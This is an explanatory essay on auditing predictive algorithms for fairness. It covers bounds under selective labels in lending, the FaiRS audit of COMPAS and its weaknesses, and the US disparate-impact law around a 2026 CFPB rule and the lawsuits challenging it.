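Two of the paper's three authors later worked on this problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) allows funded and unfunded people with the same features to have different risks, but the analyst must set a limit on the difference. The method then gives a range for each quantity instead of a single number.

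In the example above, a quarter of the high-risk applicants got loans, and half of those defaulted. Suppose the analyst believes that unfunded applicants are between two-thirds and one and a half times as risky as funded ones of the same kind. Unfunded high-risk applicants then have a risk between 33% and 75%, and the risk for all high-risk applicants is between 37.5% and 69%. For low-risk applicants, most of whom got loans, the range is only 9.7% to 10.5%. The average score of would-be defaulters in group 1 is between 0.48 and 0.53, so the funded-only figure of 0.392 is still clearly too low. But if the difference between funded and unfunded people can vary by group, the gap in average score between the two groups' would-be defaulters could be from about 0.03 to 0.14.

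The analyst can sometimes get the limit from data. One source is a related outcome that the lender can see for everyone, such as default on a credit card. Suppose card default and loan default match for 90% of funded applicants and 90% of unfunded ones, and 5% of the unfunded default on a card. Then between 5% and 15% of the unfunded would default on the loan. Another source is random assignment of applicants to decision makers. If a lenient loan officer funds 80% of applicants of a given type, and 8% of all applicants of that type get a loan and default, the true default rate for that type is between 8% and 28%, because the unfunded 20% could all repay or all default. Combining data from several officers can narrow the range.

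Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on personal loan applications to the same Australian bank. Changing the limit considerably changed which applicants the models rated as low or high risk. In an analysis that ignored hidden information, an existing credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much hidden information would make that difference disappear, which they call the breakdown level. A regulator can then judge whether that much is plausible.

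This approach can check the benchmark and the model that FaiRS returns, but it doesn't search the set of good models. For an audit, a range for the difference in loss between the two models is better than a separate range for each, because the same missing outcomes affect both models and much of the uncertainty may cancel out.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use a similar comparison but set no limit on hidden information. They ask whether a single alternative would improve on an existing yes-or-no algorithm whatever the missing outcomes were. They fill in each missing outcome with the existing algorithm's own decision, as if it had been right about every unfunded applicant. This is the hardest case for an alternative, because a missing outcome affects the comparison only when the two algorithms disagree, and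 the alternative is then wrong every time they do.

Suppose that, within one group, an alternative algorithm makes 25 fewer errors than the existing one on funded applicants, and the two disagree about 20 unfunded applicants. Even if the alternative is wrong about all 20, it makes 5 fewer errors overall. If they disagreed about 30, the alternative could make up to 5 more errors overall, and the data would not be enough to tell which algorithm is more accurate.

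Liu and colleagues consider alternatives with no larger gap than the existing algorithm, and show how to find the one with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy for both groups. If no alternative has a guaranteed improvement, then for some possible set of missing outcomes, no alternative can improve on the existing algorithm's accuracy or fairness without worsening the other or reducing accuracy for one of the groups. This standard is stricter than that of FaiRS, which lets average loss rise a little and doesn't protect each group's accuracy separately.

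A finding that holds for every possible set of missing outcomes would be strong evidence in an audit, but the result covers only classification error, the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, combined with statistical parity. It doesn't apply to the balance measures or to the squared error of a probability score. It also requires some funded applicants of every kind, including both defaulters and repayers. Liu and colleagues are still working on a way to account for sampling error in this case. Their statistical test for a less discriminatory alternative works with other measures of loss, but it relies on selection on observables.

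## Testing the claim that a disparity is unavoidable

An institution whose model scores one group worse than another may say the gap is unavoidable. This could mean that no imperfect model can be equal on every measure when the outcome is more common in one group, which is a mathematical fact. It could also mean that a model with a smaller gap would be less accurate. Whether that is true depends on the data, and it is the only version of the claim that FaiRS can test.

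### What the mathematics rules out

Chouldechova proved the mathematical version in her 2017 article *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It concerns tools that label people high-risk or low-risk, and it connects four numbers within a group:

- the base rate *p*, the share of people who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk;
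- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

For any such tool,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 300 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 150 | 120 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 105 | 84 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 175 | 140 |
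| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 70 | 56 |
| All non-reoffenders | 150 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 0.467 | 0.311 |

A person who will not reoffend is 50% more likely to be labeled high-risk in group 1 than in group 2. The developer could lower group 1's false positive rate to 0.311 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 53% of the group's reoffenders instead of 30%. The conflict is avoidable only if the base rates are equal, the predictions are perfect, or the tool labels nobody high-risk.

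The identity doesn't justify a gap of any particular size. With a PPV of 0.8 in both groups and the same FNR, the false positive rates would be 0.175 and 0.117, and the gap would shrink from 0.156 to 0.058. The identity also doesn't prevent a developer from closing one gap completely. A tool that labelled people by coin toss would be useless, but its error rates would be equal in both groups. FaiRS excludes useless models by limiting their loss, but puts no condition on predictive value. If it can't reduce a disparity to zero, the reason is the loss limit, the model class or the search, not the 2017 result.

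### The COMPAS audit

Coston and colleagues tested the claim that a disparity is unavoidable on COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) built using up to 137 features. They used ProPublica's records on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, half for training and half for testing. They considered logistic regression models that used a defendant's age and number of prior offenses, including squared terms. Earlier research had found that simple models with age and criminal history perform about as well as COMPAS. They set the loss tolerance at 1% above the training loss of COMPAS.

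The table gives the gap in average scores on the test data. A positive number means Black defendants have a higher average than white defendants.

| Gap by race | Smallest found | Largest found | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants (statistical parity) | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Reoffenders (positive class) | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Non-reoffenders (negative class) | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

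On all three measures, COMPAS had a larger gap than the most disparate model that FaiRS found. The difference is within sampling error for reoffenders but clear for the other two measures. Among non-reoffenders, the least disparate model had a gap about three-quarters smaller than COMPAS's. Coston and colleagues conclude that COMPAS has an "unjustified" disparate impact. They add that eliminating the gaps among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders may be impossible without harming performance, because the smallest gaps FaiRS found were still above zero.

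The results for age were different. The gap between defendants under 25 and older ones ranged from −0.296 to 0.433 for all defendants, from −0.207 to 0.260 for reoffenders and from −0.040 to 0.329 for non-reoffenders. All three ranges include zero and the corresponding COMPAS gaps of 0.173, 0.101 and 0.200. The ranges are probably so wide because age is one of the models' two inputs. A model can raise or lower young people's scores directly, but it can change the racial gap only through age and prior offenses.

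### Whether a smaller gap is free

For race, the range for all defendants also includes zero, so a mixture of the two extreme models can close that gap. It needs one-third of the most disparate model and two-thirds of the least disparate one:

disparity = 1/3 × 0.120 + 2/3 × (−0.060) = 0

test loss = 1/3 × 0.067 + 2/3 × 0.095 ≈ 0.086

COMPAS has a test loss of 0.102, so a county that switched from it to the mixture would close the gap and lower its loss. But the most disparate model has a loss of only 0.067, and closing the gap raises that by 0.019. If Coston and colleagues had used this model as the benchmark, a 1% tolerance would have allowed a loss of about 0.068, and mixing the same two models would have reduced the gap only from 0.120 to about 0.116. A reduction that doesn't raise the loss for a county using COMPAS may therefore raise it considerably for one that already has a better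 model.

A more basic problem with the COMPAS comparison is that COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, and the audit's measures depend on how widely the scores are spread. Moving every COMPAS score halfway towards 0.5 would halve the three gaps, to 0.097, 0.078 and 0.087, all below the largest gaps in the table. The order of defendants would not change, so a judge who detained the riskiest fifth would still detain the same people.

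Coston and colleagues used logistic loss, which treats a score as a probability and heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a tool that ranks people well can still have a high loss if its scores are too extreme. The limit based on COMPAS may even be loose enough to admit a useless model. As printed, the paper's loss formula does not meet the method's condition on how fast the loss may change with the score. Dividing the formula by two fixes this, and the reported losses are plausible only on the halved scale. On the printed scale, a loss of 0.067 would mean that age and prior offenses could predict at least 76% of outcomes correctly, while COMPAS predicts 66%.

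On the halved scale, giving every defendant a score of 0.5 produces a loss of about 0.069, well under the limit of roughly 0.103, and a gap of zero on every measure. If this reading is right, the positive minimums in the table are not true minimums, and the mixture with no gap has a higher loss than a model that gives everyone the same score. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the training data to convert the benchmark's scores into probabilities before calculating its loss and disparity.

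Even without this problem, the positive minimums would apply only to logistic models that use these two features, at this tolerance. Coston and colleagues also overstate their result when they say that any model with a loss close to that of COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They measured average scores, and a group can have a higher average score but a lower false positive rate. If all Black non-reoffenders score 0.45, while 90% of white non-reoffenders score 0.35 and 10% score 0.85, the Black average is higher by 0.05. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the false positive rate is 0% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants.

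The largest gaps are uncertain too. A search for the most disparate model should continue until it reaches the loss limit or no model with a larger disparity remains. The search over all defendants ended with a loss of 0.067, far below the limit, so it may have stopped early. COMPAS may not belong to the set of good models, because Coston and colleagues had no access to most of its features. Its gap can therefore exceed the set's maximum without contradiction.

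### Problems with the data

ProPublica's data leave out defendants who remained incarcerated. The corrections for missing outcomes described earlier can't be applied, because they require the features of the missing people, and the dataset has neither those nor their outcomes. Coston and colleagues acknowledge this and proceed without a correction. They also assume that time spent in jail before release had no effect on reoffending, citing an earlier audit of COMPAS that reached equivalent conclusions when it accounted for such effects.

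Researchers have tested many fairness methods on the same dataset. Bao and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the dataset is a poor benchmark. Records of this kind contain measurement errors and biases, and they reflect police and court decisions as well as people's behaviour. A method that narrows a gap in the dataset may therefore do little to make a real court fairer. These problems matter more for the audit's conclusions about COMPAS than for its demonstration of FaiRS.

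### What the audit means in law

Coston and colleagues write that COMPAS "fails an audit of the 'business necessity' defense". They draw this conclusion from their own formalisation; it is not a court's finding. Courts usually compare how often a practice selects people from each group, so an auditor would also have to choose a cutoff and compare the resulting decisions.

It is also unclear which law would apply. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) names three federal statutes under which people have brought disparate-impact claims. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. None of them governs how a county treats criminal defendants.

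The closest federal route was probably Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to organisations that receive federal money. But a 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private plaintiffs from suing under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, and the Justice Department rescinded its own regulations of this kind in December 2025, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* describes. A constitutional equal protection claim requires proof of intent, which a search for alternative models can't supply by itself. State law may offer other routes, but at present the audit of a tool like COMPAS is mainly useful for making a case to policymakers.

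### Who should search

In hiring, housing and lending cases, the plaintiff usually has to find a less discriminatory alternative after the defendant has justified its practice. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should instead have a duty to search reasonably for one before they deploy a model with disparate effects. A rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or expertise to build a rival credit model. The company already trains and compares many models to find an accurate one, so also comparing their disparities adds little work.

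Their legal argument relies on an ambiguity in the history of employment law. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and some lower courts then required employers to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court said in passing that it was up to the complaining party to show an alternative, and this became the standard procedure. Federal agencies nevertheless told employers, in guidelines from 1978, to look for alternatives when validating a hiring test.

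Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 but did not settle the matter. For alternatives, it referred to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court made such cases much harder to win. Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that alternatives can still bear on whether the employer's practice is necessary. They also read the cases as allowing an alternative that is slightly less effective or costs somewhat more, which would support a loss tolerance above zero.

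They cite the independent monitor of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, as evidence that such searches work. The monitor found models with less disparity and similar performance, although its search covered only part of the development process. Black, Koepke and colleagues say that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, but they accept that it may not be much less discriminatory, especially if the original model makes few errors. The test on crime rates, for example, produced a modest improvement. A company required to search would find out how much it could improve, which would sometimes be very little.

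### What counts as a less discriminatory model

A court would still have to decide whether a proposed model qualifies. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that measured accuracy and disparity are not enough to decide this. Suppose the plaintiff has the lender's original training data and a list of everyone who has applied since. If no two applicants are identical, the plaintiff can write a rule that approves exactly the people in the training data who repaid and every later applicant. The rule has perfect accuracy on the training data and no disparity among later applicants, but no lender could use it.

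Developers normally catch such rules by testing on held-out data, which they did not use to build the model. Laufer and colleagues say there are no held-out data in court, because the plaintiff can see all the available records before proposing an alternative. Newer records may not help test accuracy, since repayment can take years to observe and rejected applicants have no repayment record. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court has to use a standard of reasonableness to judge how well a model is likely to work in future. One consideration is whether the alternative is much more complex than the original, because simpler models tend to work better on new data.

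FaiRS partly addresses this concern when the user chooses a simple model class. Coston and colleagues also tested their COMPAS models on held-out records. But a plaintiff who tried hundreds of models on the same test records could find one that looked good by luck, so an auditor should fix the class, tolerance and disparity measure in advance. A court could also appoint someone to keep a set of records that neither side has seen.

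Laufer and colleagues also found that group sizes and base rates limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, but that a classifier with less disparity exists in most reasonable settings. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. They argue that this difficulty is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice, although a company might cite it as a reason not to search. In their experiments, randomly generating alternatives within the same model class sometimes reduced disparity on new data without making the model less useful.

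### US credit law in 2026

Until recently, the regulation that implements ECOA and its official commentary contained an "effects test", dating from 1977, that was almost the same as the test Coston and colleagues formalised. It covered both business need and less disparate alternatives.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for the test. The CFPB argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws, and that the old regulation was based only on congressional reports. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and adopted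 the rule as proposed.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Lenders still break the law if they deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. An audit with FaiRS can show that a smaller disparity was possible, but not that the lender intended the larger one.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disputes the bureau's reading in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It notes that regulators and courts have interpreted the law differently for 50 years, and that Congress said in 1976 that it wanted *Griggs* to guide the use of ECOA. A borrower could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the statute, but would have to persuade the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement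 Standards*, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two nonprofits and two consultancies that specialise in fair lending filed one of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in Washington, D.C., on May 27. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary and exceeds the bureau's authority, that the bureau skipped required procedures, and that the acting director's appointment was invalid. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Judge Beryl Howell has set a schedule for written arguments that runs into January 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

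The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the other suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC helps represent the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from one side of the case. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, and the rule remains in force.

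Plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers under Title VII and against mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulations on disparate impact. Repeal would leave the Fair Housing Act's protections in place but could make them harder to enforce, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

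For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the main alternative to ECOA is state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be illegal there. A US bank that used FaiRS on unsecured personal loans, like those in the Australian experiment, would need to check the law of each state where it lends.
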